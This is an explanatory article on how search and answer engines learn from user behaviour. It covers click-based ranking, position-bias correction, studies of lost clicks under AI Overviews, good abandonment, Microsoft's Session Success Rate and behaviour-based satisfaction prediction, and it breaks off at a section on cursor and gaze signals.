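# Feedback signals for training answer engines when users stop clicking

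## How search engines learned from clicks, and how answer engines work

A web search engine takes a short query and lists pages that may match it, ranked by score. An answer engine also searches for pages, but it then uses them to write a direct answer, which the user can read without opening a page. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, ChatGPT search and Perplexity are answer engines. Developers of both need to know whether the output for each query was good, but they can pay people to grade only a small fraction of it.

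Some of that knowledge comes from explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a survey score. Most users rarely give it, so search engines rely on implicit feedback, which is evidence about quality taken from users' ordinary behaviour. For more than twenty years, the main implicit signal has been the click on a search result. An answer written on the page removes the reason for many of those clicks, and they have fallen, so developers of answer engines have to look for other signals. How well any other signal can replace clicks depends on what clicks supplied.

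### From clicks to labels

A results page usually holds about ten links, and for each link the engine can record whether the user skipped it, clicked it and stayed away, or clicked it and soon came back. Each record covers one document and one query. These records are well suited to training a ranking model because the model also scores each document for a query, then sorts the documents by score.

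Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) introduced one of the earliest methods for training on such records. For every search, the system stored the query, the ranking it showed and the links the user clicked. Users didn't have to do anything extra, because each link led first to an intermediate server, which logged the click and then forwarded the browser to the page.

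A click doesn't always mean that a page is relevant. Joachims examined clicks from about 1,400 queries for each of three ranking methods on a search engine for Carnegie Mellon's computer science pages. People judged the methods to be substantially different in quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users scan the top ten or so links and click the most promising ones, even if all of them are poor and a far better page is at rank 50.

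Clicks can be used to compare links. Suppose a user clicks links 1, 3 and 7. If the user read from the top down, they saw link 2 and skipped it before clicking link 3, so link 3 probably suits them better than link 2. By the same reasoning, link 7 probably suits them better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 provides no comparison because there was nothing above it, and links 8 to 10 can't be compared because the user may not have looked that far.

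Joachims then trained a scoring function on these pairs. Each combination of query q and page d becomes a list of features, Φ(q, d), such as the overlap between the query and the page's title or the page's rank in another search engine. The score is a weighted sum, w · Φ(q, d), and training looks for weights w under which the preferred page outscores the skipped one in as many pairs as possible. An exact solution is computationally intractable, so the method, Ranking SVM, allows each pair a shortfall ξ:

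w · Φ(q, preferred) ≥ w · Φ(q, skipped) + 1 − ξ

It then keeps both the total shortfall and the weights small. Small weights make it less likely to fit the noise in a few clicks.

About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund tried the result in late 2001, on a search engine that pooled links from Google and four competitors. After 260 training queries, Joachims compared the learned ranking with Google's by merging the two into one list, so that at any depth a user had seen almost equally many links from each. Over 88 queries, users clicked more of the learned ranking's links 29 times and more of Google's 13 times; the rest were ties or searches without a click. The learned ranking also beat a plain merge of the same five engines, by 21 queries to 9, so pooling alone doesn't explain its advantage. The group was small and shared similar interests (the training gave extra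 weight to CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers), so the experiment shows that a few hundred searches can fit a ranking to a particular community, but not how well the method would work for the general public.

A click happens before the user has read the page, so it mostly reflects the title and the snippet. To judge whether the page was useful, search engines look at dwell time, how long the user stays after clicking. The usual rule counts a click as satisfied if the user stays 30 seconds or more. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) traces this rule to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005), which compared searchers' behaviour with satisfaction ratings they gave through a browser plug-in.

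A fixed dwell-time threshold is a crude measure of satisfaction. Kim and colleagues describe a user who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a difficult page that, in the judges' view, did not satisfy them. Another user, looking for a side dish for chicken parmesan, was satisfied after 19 seconds. Of the clicks the judges reviewed, 82.8% counted as satisfied, so a rule that approved every click would be right most of the time. Dwell time is therefore useful for finding the unsatisfied minority. Kim and colleagues improved on the fixed threshold by modelling typical dwell times separately for different topics and reading levels.

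The engine estimates dwell time as the time between a click and the user's next click or query on the results page, because it cannot observe the visit itself. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* illustrates the error with a search for "Garfield" in which the engine might measure 145 seconds where the browser recorded 40.

### Position bias and its correction

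Joachims's pairs rest on an assumption about how people read a results page. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) examined this assumption using eye tracking and compared clicks with manual relevance judgements. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased", and that they are hard to interpret as absolute judgements of relevance but reasonably accurate as preferences between links.

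However, each preference pair ranks a clicked link over a skipped one that appeared above it, so every pair contradicts the order on the screen. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, note that a model trained on such pairs tends to reverse the ranking unless its designers add a safeguard. In the 2002 experiments, Joachims had added 50 artificial pairs for every clicked link, each placing that link above a randomly chosen page.

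The 2016 paper goes back to single clicks and corrects them for position bias, the tendency to click what is shown higher up, whatever its quality. It starts from a simple model of examination:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(relevant)

In this model, the chance that a user examines a result depends only on its rank. In the simplest version, a user clicks a result if and only if they have examined it and it suits their need.

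Suppose an engine shows page A at rank 1 and page B at rank 5, 1,000 times each, and users examine rank 1 in 90% of showings and rank 5 in 30%. A gets 180 clicks and B gets 90, so the raw click rates are 18% and 9%, and a model trained on them would rate A twice as high as B. But users looked at B only about 300 times. Dividing each click rate by the chance of examination gives 0.18 / 0.9 = 20% for A and 0.09 / 0.3 = 30% for B, so B is the better page.

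In training, the same division gives each click a weight. A click at rank 1 counts 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a click at rank 5 counts 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Researchers call the chance of examination the propensity and the correction inverse propensity scoring. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains these terms in a comparison of ways to learn from user behaviour. The correction works on average because users see a relevant page at rank 5 in only 30% of showings, but it contributes 1/0.3 each time. Its average contribution is therefore 0.3 × 1/0.3 = 1, the same as if everyone had looked. The method also doesn't need to determine whether a user who didn't click disliked the page or never saw it, because only clicks enter the sum.

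The method needs every relevant page to have some chance of being seen. A page at rank 10,000 gets no clicks, so there is nothing to weight. The method also needs to know how often users examine each rank. The click log alone can't separate this from page quality, because engines put their better pages on top. Joachims and colleagues estimated the examination rates with a small experiment that randomly moved results from lower ranks to the top. If the same pages draw three times as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 5, users must examine rank 1 three times as often. The ratio is enough, because multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the order of the pages. When they tried the method on a working search engine, the search results improved substantially.

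Live web traffic is messier than the model. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports that algorithms meant to learn examination rates from real search logs produced rates that did not even decline at lower ranks. The paper lists invalid clicks, deliberate attacks and the effects of how results look on the page as suspected causes. It instead uses fixed weights derived from the share of clicks at each position: 1 at rank 1, 1.89 at rank 5 and 2.51 at rank 10. Corrected click counts are only as reliable as the estimated examination rates. In the example above, these weights would change the result, because page B's 90 clicks would count as 170 and page A would stay narrowly ahead with 180.

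### What the Google trial revealed

The US government's antitrust case against Google showed how heavily a large search engine relies on these records. In its September opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described Google's click systems, drawing on trial testimony and internal documents. Google records which link a user clicks, how long the pointer hovers over a link, and whether and how quickly the user comes back from a page.

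Navboost adds up queries and clicks for ordinary web results. Testimony described it as a "memorization system" and as a giant table where the engine can look up what earlier users chose for a query. Google trains it on 13 months of data from users worldwide, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to receive. Glue also covers the rest of the results page, including images, maps and information panels. It stores the text and language of the query, the user's location and type of device, everything that appeared on the page, and the clicks, hovers and time spent there.

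A table of past behaviour helps little with a query that hardly anyone has typed before. For these queries, Google has RankEmbed and its later version RankEmbedBERT, neural networks that match queries with pages by meaning, so they can find a good page even if it lacks some of the query's words. Although Google has the largest store of clicks, it also pays human raters to score results, and it trains both models on those scores and a portion of 70 days of search logs. This is a hundredth of the data used to train earlier ranking models, yet the results are better, and a Google vice-president testified that RankEmbedBERT helped particularly with rare queries. The court considered the click data behind Glue and RankEmbed valuable enough to order Google to share it with competitors.

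*How Google Click Signals Drive SEO Rankings and AI Answers*, Shepard's newsletter article for marketers, adds details from leaked Google documentation. The documentation lists fields named goodClicks, badClicks and lastLongestClicks, which Shepard interprets as counts of long visits, short visits and visits that ended the search. That would closely fit the dwell-time research, but as Shepard acknowledges, the field names show only that Google has a place to store such counts.

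The court had far less evidence about the use of clicks in writing AI answers than in ranking pages. Google does not use click-and-query data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its Gemini language models. It considered doing so but decided that the benefit did not justify the cost. It does use "Search data" to train MAGIT, a version of Gemini that produces text for AI Overviews, but the plaintiffs never established what kind of data this was, how much of it Google used or whether it mattered.

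### How an answer engine works

An answer engine goes through several stages before it shows the user anything to react to. *NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence, using the example request "Plan a trip to attend SIGIR 2025". SIGIR is a research conference on information retrieval, held in Padua that year.

The system begins by splitting the question, because no single web page is likely to contain the whole plan. A language model might turn it into separate searches for the conference dates, the route to Padua and hotels near the venue.

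Next it retrieves passages for each of these searches. This stage resembles ordinary web search, except that the system usually ranks paragraphs or other short chunks of text instead of whole pages. A long travel guide may contribute only two sentences about the train from Venice.

The language model then receives the question and the selected passages, and writes the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the model use pages newer than its training data, but the model can still misread a passage or add a claim that no passage supports.

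Finally, the system shows the answer, often with citations that link individual statements to their sources. The user can follow a citation, ask another question, press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or leave.

Google offers this in two forms. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary links for some searches, with links to supporting pages. Google's search team adapts Gemini models to write them. AI Mode is a separate part of Google Search that gives a written answer instead of the usual list of links and lets the user ask follow-up questions. It runs several related searches for one question, a technique Google calls query fan-out.

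According to Shepard, both products often summarise the pages that rank highest for the original query or the fan-out searches. If so, Google's click-trained ranking still influences which pages an answer draws on, even when nobody clicks on the answer.

Feedback can also change the model that writes the text. The model produces several answers to a question, a scoring method gives each one a number, called a reward signal, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

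A single score for the whole answer is much less specific than a click. If a user skips link 2 and clicks link 3, the feedback concerns two particular pages. If a user presses thumbs-down on the trip to Padua, the system may have failed to search for hotels, retrieved the dates of an earlier conference, or found the right page and copied the price wrongly. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of a system, or which words of an answer, caused the outcome. Dai and colleagues regard it as the central weakness of AI search. They argue that web search improved in a loop: more users produced more document-level labels, which led to better rankings, which attracted more users. In answer engines, complaints about the final text do not reach the stage at fault.

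Their paper makes an argument and a proposal but does not measure how much quality is lost when the loop breaks. The court's findings suggest some caution about the size of that loss. Google had far more click data than its competitors, yet the evidence showed no distinct advantage for its Gemini app over other chatbots in factual accuracy. Better retrieval did matter to the witnesses. An OpenAI executive testified that Google's index data would help OpenAI build a better product faster, and rare queries were the hardest to serve.

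The few clicks that remain may also mean something different. At the time of the hearing, the Gemini app showed an icon that led to related Google searches, but users "very rarely" clicked it. The Google executive who testified to this considered it "a failure of the product" if a user had to search after using Gemini.

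## Clicks on sources: how many remain and what they mean

How many clicks an answer engine still gets depends on the product. Users still click Google's ordinary results fairly often when an AI Overview appears above them, but they rarely click in products that show little besides the answer.

### How many clicks an AI Overview removes

A simple comparison of searches with and without overviews can mislead, because Google is more likely to show an overview when the query is a question, and people may click less after such queries anyway. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 desktop users in the United States, who used a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google Search unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview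 and moved the other results up to fill the gap. In a survey afterwards, more than 95% of each group said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose extension hid it. The share of searches without any outside click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. On the remaining searches, which had no overview to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the overview is the likely cause of the difference. Hiding overviews didn't change how many searches people made.

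The June 2026 revision barely changes these results. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the revised figures are overviews on 41% of searches and 0.37 clicks compared with 0.62, a 39.8% reduction.

An engine that trains on clicks loses a training label with every lost click. Of 1,000 searches, about 420 show an overview. These yield about 160 clicks, compared with about 256 if no overview appeared. The other 580 searches yield about 365 clicks, so the total falls by 15%, from roughly 620 to 525.

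Google therefore keeps most of its click data, but the loss is uneven. Almost all of it occurs when the overview is at the top of the page. In those searches, clicks on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, and clicks on the second fell from 0.09 to 0.04. Google also loses training labels mainly on informational searches, the kind its overviews are meant to answer. In the revised paper, these searches made up 71% of the total and gained 0.26 clicks each when the extension hid the overview. For searches aimed at a particular website or a transaction, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

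Participants in both groups rated their satisfaction with Google Search at about 4 out of 5, and their ratings of information quality and ease of finding information also matched. The survey covered two weeks of searching, so it can't show whether any particular overview helped. But the results suggest that clicks can fall by more than a third on many searches without users feeling less satisfied, so it would be wrong for an engine to treat the lower click rate as a drop in quality.

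Agarwal and Sen also sent 295 participants to AI Mode for every search. These users made 0.36 outside clicks per search, against 0.52 in the group with ordinary Google, and rated their satisfaction at only 2.9. But many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat this part as exploratory. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left before the survey, which would inflate the satisfaction score. The click rate is also inflated, because a whole conversation counts as one search.

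Wang, Gleason and colleagues found a similar pattern in *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, a field experiment with 1,100 participants published in August 2026. According to Lazuk's summary in *Examining New Research* (2026), removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, while giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. The AI Mode group also reported less trust and satisfaction, and its use of competing search engines rose by 11.2 points.

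Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. After Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an earlier, much higher estimate of about 15%.

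The Wikipedia effect is smaller than the one in the browser experiment partly because it averages over many visits that no overview could have affected. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed overviews for only some searches there. Although Wikipedia is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often, any visits from those citations were too few to offset the loss.

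All these figures may already understate the change. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* reports tracking data from July to September 2026 in which overviews appeared in searches for most of the brand names checked. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (2026) reports that in late August Google also began to open some overviews as full AI Mode-style answers by default.

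### How often users click a citation

Agarwal and Sen's totals include clicks from anywhere on the results page. Clicks on the sources cited in the answer are much rarer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, written for the Pew Research Center, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults. Users clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

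The browsing data are from March 2025, when only 18% of searches produced an overview. At those rates, 1,000 searches would yield about two clicks on citations, which a handful of fake clicks could outnumber. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the study counted only the first three citations and looked only at the next page each person visited. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, so some citations may have differed from those users saw in March.

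ChatGPT sends users to other websites more often than that, but still rarely. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used records of US desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025 and detected a visit to an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough, since a session can contain several questions and some ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. But the gap between the two services was almost as large within the same household.

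Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit to another site from it over the ten months, compared with 9.6% for Google. Training an engine on source clicks from ChatGPT would therefore fit it to the preferences of a minority of ChatGPT's users.

Citation clicks are much more common in at least one setting. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post. When they searched the newspaper's archive, some readers saw only ordinary results, while others also saw an AI answer above the results that cited up to five articles. With the AI answer, the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points. The share followed by a visit to a cited article rose by 14 points, and the share followed by another search rose by 11.

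People who search a newspaper's archive may want to read an article anyway, which could explain why they opened cited sources so much more than Google's users did. The way clicks were counted could also have raised the total, because an article counted as a cited source if an answer had cited it earlier in the session, even if the reader opened it from the ordinary list.

### Why a click no longer means what it did

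On a traditional results page, users usually have to click to get the information. An answer already gives them some of it, so a click reflects what is still missing. Lee and colleagues suggest that readers may click for detail, to verify a claim or to fill a gap. Readers may also click because the answer made them curious. Clicking to fill a gap is a bad sign for the answer, while clicking out of curiosity is a good one. Clicking to verify a claim could mean that the answer looked doubtful, or only that the question was important enough to check.

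The click log records every click on a source in the same way, whatever the reader's reason, and this can reverse the old rule that more clicks mean better quality. Suppose an engine tests two answers to a question, showing each to 1,000 people. Answer A gives 900 of them everything they need, and answer B does so for 500. Assume that 2% of satisfied readers click a source out of curiosity and 30% of unsatisfied readers click one to find what is missing. Answer A then gets 18 + 30 = 48 clicks, and answer B gets 10 + 150 = 160. A model trained to get more clicks would learn to write answers like B.

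The opposite rule, that fewer clicks are better, is no safer. It would reward answers that discourage checking or make their sources hard to find, and it would count readers who gave up in frustration as successes.

Clicks can also misrepresent how useful a source was. Suppose the answer about the trip to Padua from the previous section copies the train times in full from one page and names a hotel from another without giving its price. Readers will click the hotel page to see the price, but they have no reason to open the timetable, although it supplied the most useful part of the answer. A ranking model trained on these clicks would favour the hotel page and could eventually stop retrieving the timetable.

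The click model used to correct for position bias needs another factor to describe this:

P(click) = P(something is still missing) × P(examined) × P(the page seems likely to supply it)

Moving links around the page can show how likely users are to examine a link, but not how likely an answer is to leave something out. The second probability also changes whenever the model words the answer differently. If the answer already contains everything useful from a page, the chance of a click is close to zero, so there are almost no clicks to correct. An engine with ordinary results could hide the answer from a small random group of users, as Agarwal and Sen's extension did, and learn from their clicks. Those clicks would show which pages people choose when they have no answer, but not which pages help a model write one.

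Click rates also depend on the user's task. Shi and colleagues couldn't see what people asked ChatGPT, so they looked at the other websites each household visited within 15 minutes of a session. Sessions near visits to programming and technical sites led to an outside website 13.6% of the time, and sessions near visits to academic sites did so 12.9% of the time. Sessions near visits to reference sites had one of the lowest rates. A programmer may need to open the documentation or download a tool however good the answer is, while someone looking up a date can stop once the answer gives it. Differences in raw click rates between topics would therefore reflect the tasks more than the answers.

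### Google's claim of better clicks

Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* says that total organic clicks are "relatively stable" from one year to the next and that their average quality has risen. It defines a quality click as one after which the user doesn't quickly return to the results. Google suggests that an overview introduces a topic and people then click to explore it in depth. The post includes no underlying figures and doesn't separate clicks on citations from clicks on ordinary results.

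In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested whether overviews mainly remove careless clicks, in which case the remaining visits should look better. As PPC Land reports, they measured how often users pressed the back button to return to the results, how often a visit ended within ten seconds without further activity, and how long users stayed. None of these measures differed meaningfully between users who saw overviews and users who didn't.

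The experiment compared two groups over the same weeks, so total clicks could still have been stable over the year if people searched more for other reasons. But its results count against the claim that overviews filter out poor clicks. By these measures, the roughly 100 labels lost per 1,000 searches were about as good as the ones that remained.

Neither Google's definition nor these measures can show why someone clicked. A user who opens a source to check one number may find it in five seconds and go back satisfied, but the usual 30-second rule would not count that visit as a success. Another user may spend ten minutes reading the source because the answer didn't help. That long visit is good evidence that the page was useful, but an engine that also credited the answer would be rewarding an unhelpful one.

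### Position bias among citations

Users probably favour prominent citations just as they favour the top results in a list, but these studies don't measure how strongly. Agarwal and Sen found that overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page. That finding concerns the position of the whole overview rather than the position of citations within it. Google also chose where each overview appeared, so searches with an overview at the top may have differed from those with one lower down.

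The layout gives some reason to expect a large bias. Chapekis and colleagues describe a desktop version that displayed up to three sources beside the overview and hid the others behind a "Show all" button. On a phone, users might see no sources until they pressed "Show more". A source in fourth place could therefore go unclicked because hardly anyone saw it, and the same citation could have very different chances of being clicked on a phone and on a computer.

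Lee and colleagues propose experiments that keep the query and the source articles fixed while varying where the citations appear. This is harder than swapping two search results, because a citation within the text belongs to the claim it supports, and moving it means rewriting the answer. Source cards beside the answer are easier to test, since an engine can shuffle them without changing the text. Such a test would show how much attention each card position receives, but not how much attention a link gains from appearing next to a surprising claim.

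## Leaving without clicking, scrolling and time on screen

Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed that most searches with an AI Overview end without a visit to another website. Search researchers use the term "abandonment" for searches that end without a click. They call it good abandonment if the page has already answered the question, and bad abandonment if the user has given up. Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024), in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, expect abandonment to be more common when a system writes answers. Users may leave without reacting whether they have the answer or have given up on getting one.

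A click log looks the same whether users leave satisfied or give up. Chapekis and colleagues found that 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview ended with the user leaving the browser for at least five seconds, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after they controlled for query type and differences between people. Good overviews could explain it, but so could overviews that discouraged people from looking further. Telling these apart requires data on what happened before the user left, such as how long the answer was on the screen, how far the user scrolled and whether another query followed.

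### How common good abandonment is

Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, introduced the idea and made an early estimate. They randomly sampled abandoned queries from Google's 2008 logs for phones and computers in the United States, Japan and China. A query counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked a result nor searched again within 24 hours.

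The three researchers read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. A request to convert one US dollar into pounds qualified, but a search for free ringtones did not, because the user presumably wanted to download something. Including doubtful cases, they estimated that good abandonment made up at most 54.8% of abandoned queries on phones and 31.8% on computers in the United States. Japan had the lowest figures, 32.3% and 19.0%.

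The true rates were lower because Google's page did not always contain the answer. Li and colleagues found that the page clearly or possibly met the user's need in about 70% of these cases on phones and 56% on computers.

They also had to guess what each user wanted. One user was watching a basketball game in which a university team called IUPUI was playing, and searched for the name on his phone. They would have assumed from the query alone that he wanted the university's website and had failed to reach it. He only wanted to know what the letters stood for, which the results page showed.

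### Reading time and swipes on a phone

In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) gave 60 people small tasks that a results page might answer directly, such as converting a measurement or finding a celebrity's hair colour. After each task, the participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

The researchers then looked for signs of satisfaction in what had been on the phone's screen. They measured viewport time, which is how long a part of the page was visible, and adjusted it for how much of the screen that part filled:

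attributed reading time = sum over all views of (seconds × share of the screen filled by the answer)

Suppose an answer fills 60% of the screen for 10 seconds and then, after a swipe, 20% of it for 5 seconds. Its attributed reading time is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 7 seconds. A second version of the measure divides this time by the area of the answer that the user could see, so that a large answer doesn't score higher just for its size.

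Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction. Reading time per unit of area for the first answer correlated only weakly with satisfaction (correlation of 0.10). Users who swiped more were slightly less satisfied (correlation of −0.08), perhaps because they were still looking for something.

Reformulation, asking again in other words, seemed much more informative, with a correlation of −0.35, but part of that figure comes from how Williams and colleagues labeled the queries. If a participant was satisfied with a task, the researchers credited only the last query and marked every earlier one as a failure, so a query that the user went on to rewrite was very likely to be labeled a failure. In a second dataset, where outside judges rated each query, the correlation was only −0.15.

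Combining many weak signals worked better than using any one of them. A classifier that used screen behaviour, query and session data correctly labelled 75% of the 461 abandoned queries in the user study, compared with 68% for calling every abandonment bad. On 3,489 queries from a digital assistant's logs, which outside judges had labelled, the classifier reached 68%, compared with 55% for calling them all bad. Screen behaviour alone reached 64%, as did query and session data alone.

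### Microsoft's Session Success Rate

*Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) notes that earlier studies had predicted good abandonment only offline, from manually labelled data. Companies also need a measure they can use in an A/B test, which randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares what the two groups do. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a measure, Session Success Rate, which Microsoft now uses.

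Microsoft begins by sampling search sessions. A session is a run of activity by one user that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The sample includes extra sessions from phones and extra sessions with several queries because these are harder to interpret.

Trained judges then review each session. They see the queries, clicks and time spent, and watch a video recording of the whole search. Each query and each session receives at least two judgements of whether it succeeded.

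Microsoft uses these labels to build a model that scores live searches without video. For a search with a click, the signs of success are a long visit to the page, little scanning of the results and no sign of struggle in the next query. A short visit followed by more struggling suggests failure. For an abandoned search, the model looks for four things together:

- the user spent a meaningful amount of time on the results page
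- they did not scroll down immediately
- they did not scan deep into the results
- they did not rewrite the query in a way that suggests struggle

No single signal is enough to show that an answer succeeded. A long stay on the page is evidence of success if the user remained near the answer, but it is weaker evidence if they searched the whole page and then tried another query.

The last step averages the query scores. If a session has three queries and the model rates only the last one a success, the session scores 1/3. Microsoft also tried counting a session as successful if any query succeeded, or if the last one did, but the average matched the judges' session labels best.

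In the labelled sample of 6,904 queries, the judges considered 53.2% of the abandoned queries successful and 6.5% of the clicked queries unsuccessful. Treating every abandonment alike would therefore be a serious mistake, and a bigger one than treating every click as a success. The sample overrepresents hard sessions, so these percentages don't describe Microsoft's ordinary traffic.

Hwang and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.75 for their model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model classifies correctly, so random guessing would score 0.50. Ordinary accuracy is misleading here because labelling every query a success would be right 82.4% of the time without identifying any failures. The model's ordinary accuracy is slightly lower, at 81.0%. For abandoned queries alone, the model's balanced accuracy is 0.68, while Microsoft's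 previous rule for abandonments scored 0.45, which is worse than random guessing.

### How much a score of 0.68 can tell an engine

If the model correctly labels 68% of both good and bad abandonments, it would label about 685 of the 1,008 good abandonments in the sample correctly and mislabel about 284 of the 887 bad ones as good. Of the 969 abandonments it labelled good, 71% would actually be good. Without the model, guessing that an abandonment was good would be right 53% of the time.

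The 71% also depends on how common good abandonment is. If only 32% of abandonments were good, close to the upper limit that Li and colleagues estimated for American computers in 2008, half of the "good" labels would be correct. If 80% were good, 89% of those labels would be correct. Microsoft would have to adjust for its sampling to know which case is closer to its own traffic.

An A/B test can tolerate many such errors because it averages over a large number of users. With the same error rates, the share of abandonments that the model labels good is

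0.68 × (true share of good abandonments) + 0.32 × (true share of bad ones)

If a better answer raises the true share of good abandonments from 50% to 60%, the measured share rises from 50% to 53.6%. The measured change is smaller than the true one, but it is in the right direction, and a large search engine can detect it. Training on individual searches is harder, because almost three in ten of the answers the model marks as good would be mislabeled.

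Hwang and colleagues also checked Session Success Rate against 12 past experiments in which the change being tested had significantly affected Sessions per User, an established measure of how often people search. Session Success Rate moved significantly in the same direction in seven experiments, in the opposite direction in one, and not significantly in four. The two metrics agreed in six of the seven experiments that changed ranking or presentation, but in only one of the other five.

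In another ranking experiment, the click measures improved but predicted good abandonment fell. Microsoft might have released the change if it had looked only at clicks. In a different case, clicks got worse while predicted good abandonment improved, and relying on clicks might have led a team to reject a useful change. Microsoft's staff investigated further in both cases.

Across about 4,000 experiments, Session Success Rate changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as Sessions per User. This lets Microsoft run tests with fewer users and decide sooner. Some of the extra changes may not reflect real improvements or declines, since a metric that reacted to harmless layout changes would also change more often. Microsoft therefore uses Session Success Rate alongside its older measures.

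The labels could themselves be wrong, because the judges never asked the users whether they were satisfied, and the evidence they reviewed included the same kind of behaviour that the model uses. If judges mistake a long, calm look at an answer for success, the model can learn the same mistake and still match their labels.

### Predicting the rating a user would give

A Chinese study avoided this problem by collecting ratings from users. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Renmin University and the search company Baidu, used logs from an unnamed commercial search engine. A questionnaire below the engine's AI overview asked people to rate the overview from 1 to 5. The researchers matched these ratings to behaviour on 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users, and tested several ways of predicting the ratings on 1,318 of the queries.

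| Method | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule based on clicks and reformulation | 0.18 |
| Fixed rule based on dwell time | 0.29 |
| Best method using only the question and answer text | 0.37 |
| Models trained on behaviour, plus a score for the answer's quality | 0.37–0.41 |
| STaRS, the team's own method | 0.46 |

The fixed rules from traditional search did worse than a language model that read the answer without data on the user's behaviour. Adding that data still raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.41 when Wang and colleagues ran the STaRS instructions on a language model without special training.

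STaRS interprets each action in context. It first describes the actions in words, such as viewing the overview for 20 seconds or opening the second result. A language model receives this description with the query, the overview and the text of any results the user saw or opened. The model explains each action, marks it as a good sign, a bad sign or neutral, and then combines these judgements into a predicted rating.

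The team trained this model with two rewards. One depends on how close the prediction is to the user's rating:

reward = 1 − |predicted rating − actual rating| / 4

If the user gave a 2 and the model predicted a 3, this reward is 0.75. The second reward measures whether the model interpreted the individual actions correctly. Users had not labelled the actions, so a larger language model made five attempts at each case. Wang and colleagues kept only the attempts that predicted the user's actual rating, and used their most common interpretation of each action. They also dropped any action that made little difference to the larger model's prediction. Without the second reward, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.41.

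In one case, a user searched for "Conference poster layout", viewed the overview for 42.6 seconds and then searched for a two-column poster and a colour scheme. A version of the model trained without the second reward interpreted the long viewing time as a sign that the answer was comprehensive, and the new query as a sign that it was not what the user wanted. STaRS inferred that the answer was probably too long, and that the user had probably made the new query to follow its advice. The user had ticked "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted".

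STaRS's predictions are still far from accurate. A correlation of 0.46 corresponds to about 22% of the variation in ratings. Its average error was more than one point on the five-point scale, and in about half the test cases it found none of the reasons users gave. The ratings also come only from people who answered the questionnaire, who may differ from the many who ignore such requests.

Wang and colleagues tested four automatic checks of whether an overview stayed faithful to its sources, and none correlated above 0.08 with users' satisfaction ratings. The checks may be poor, or the overviews may have differed little in faithfulness. But most users can't see that an answer has misquoted a page they never opened, so neither their ratings nor their behaviour can be expected to reveal such errors in training.

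### Cursor and gaze

Cursor movements offer more detail than how long an answer stays on screen. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these movements could help train a language model. The researchers recruited 59 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 1,336 question-and-answer records. In 695 of them, participants saw answers from two models side by side and said which they preferred. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where the person was looking.

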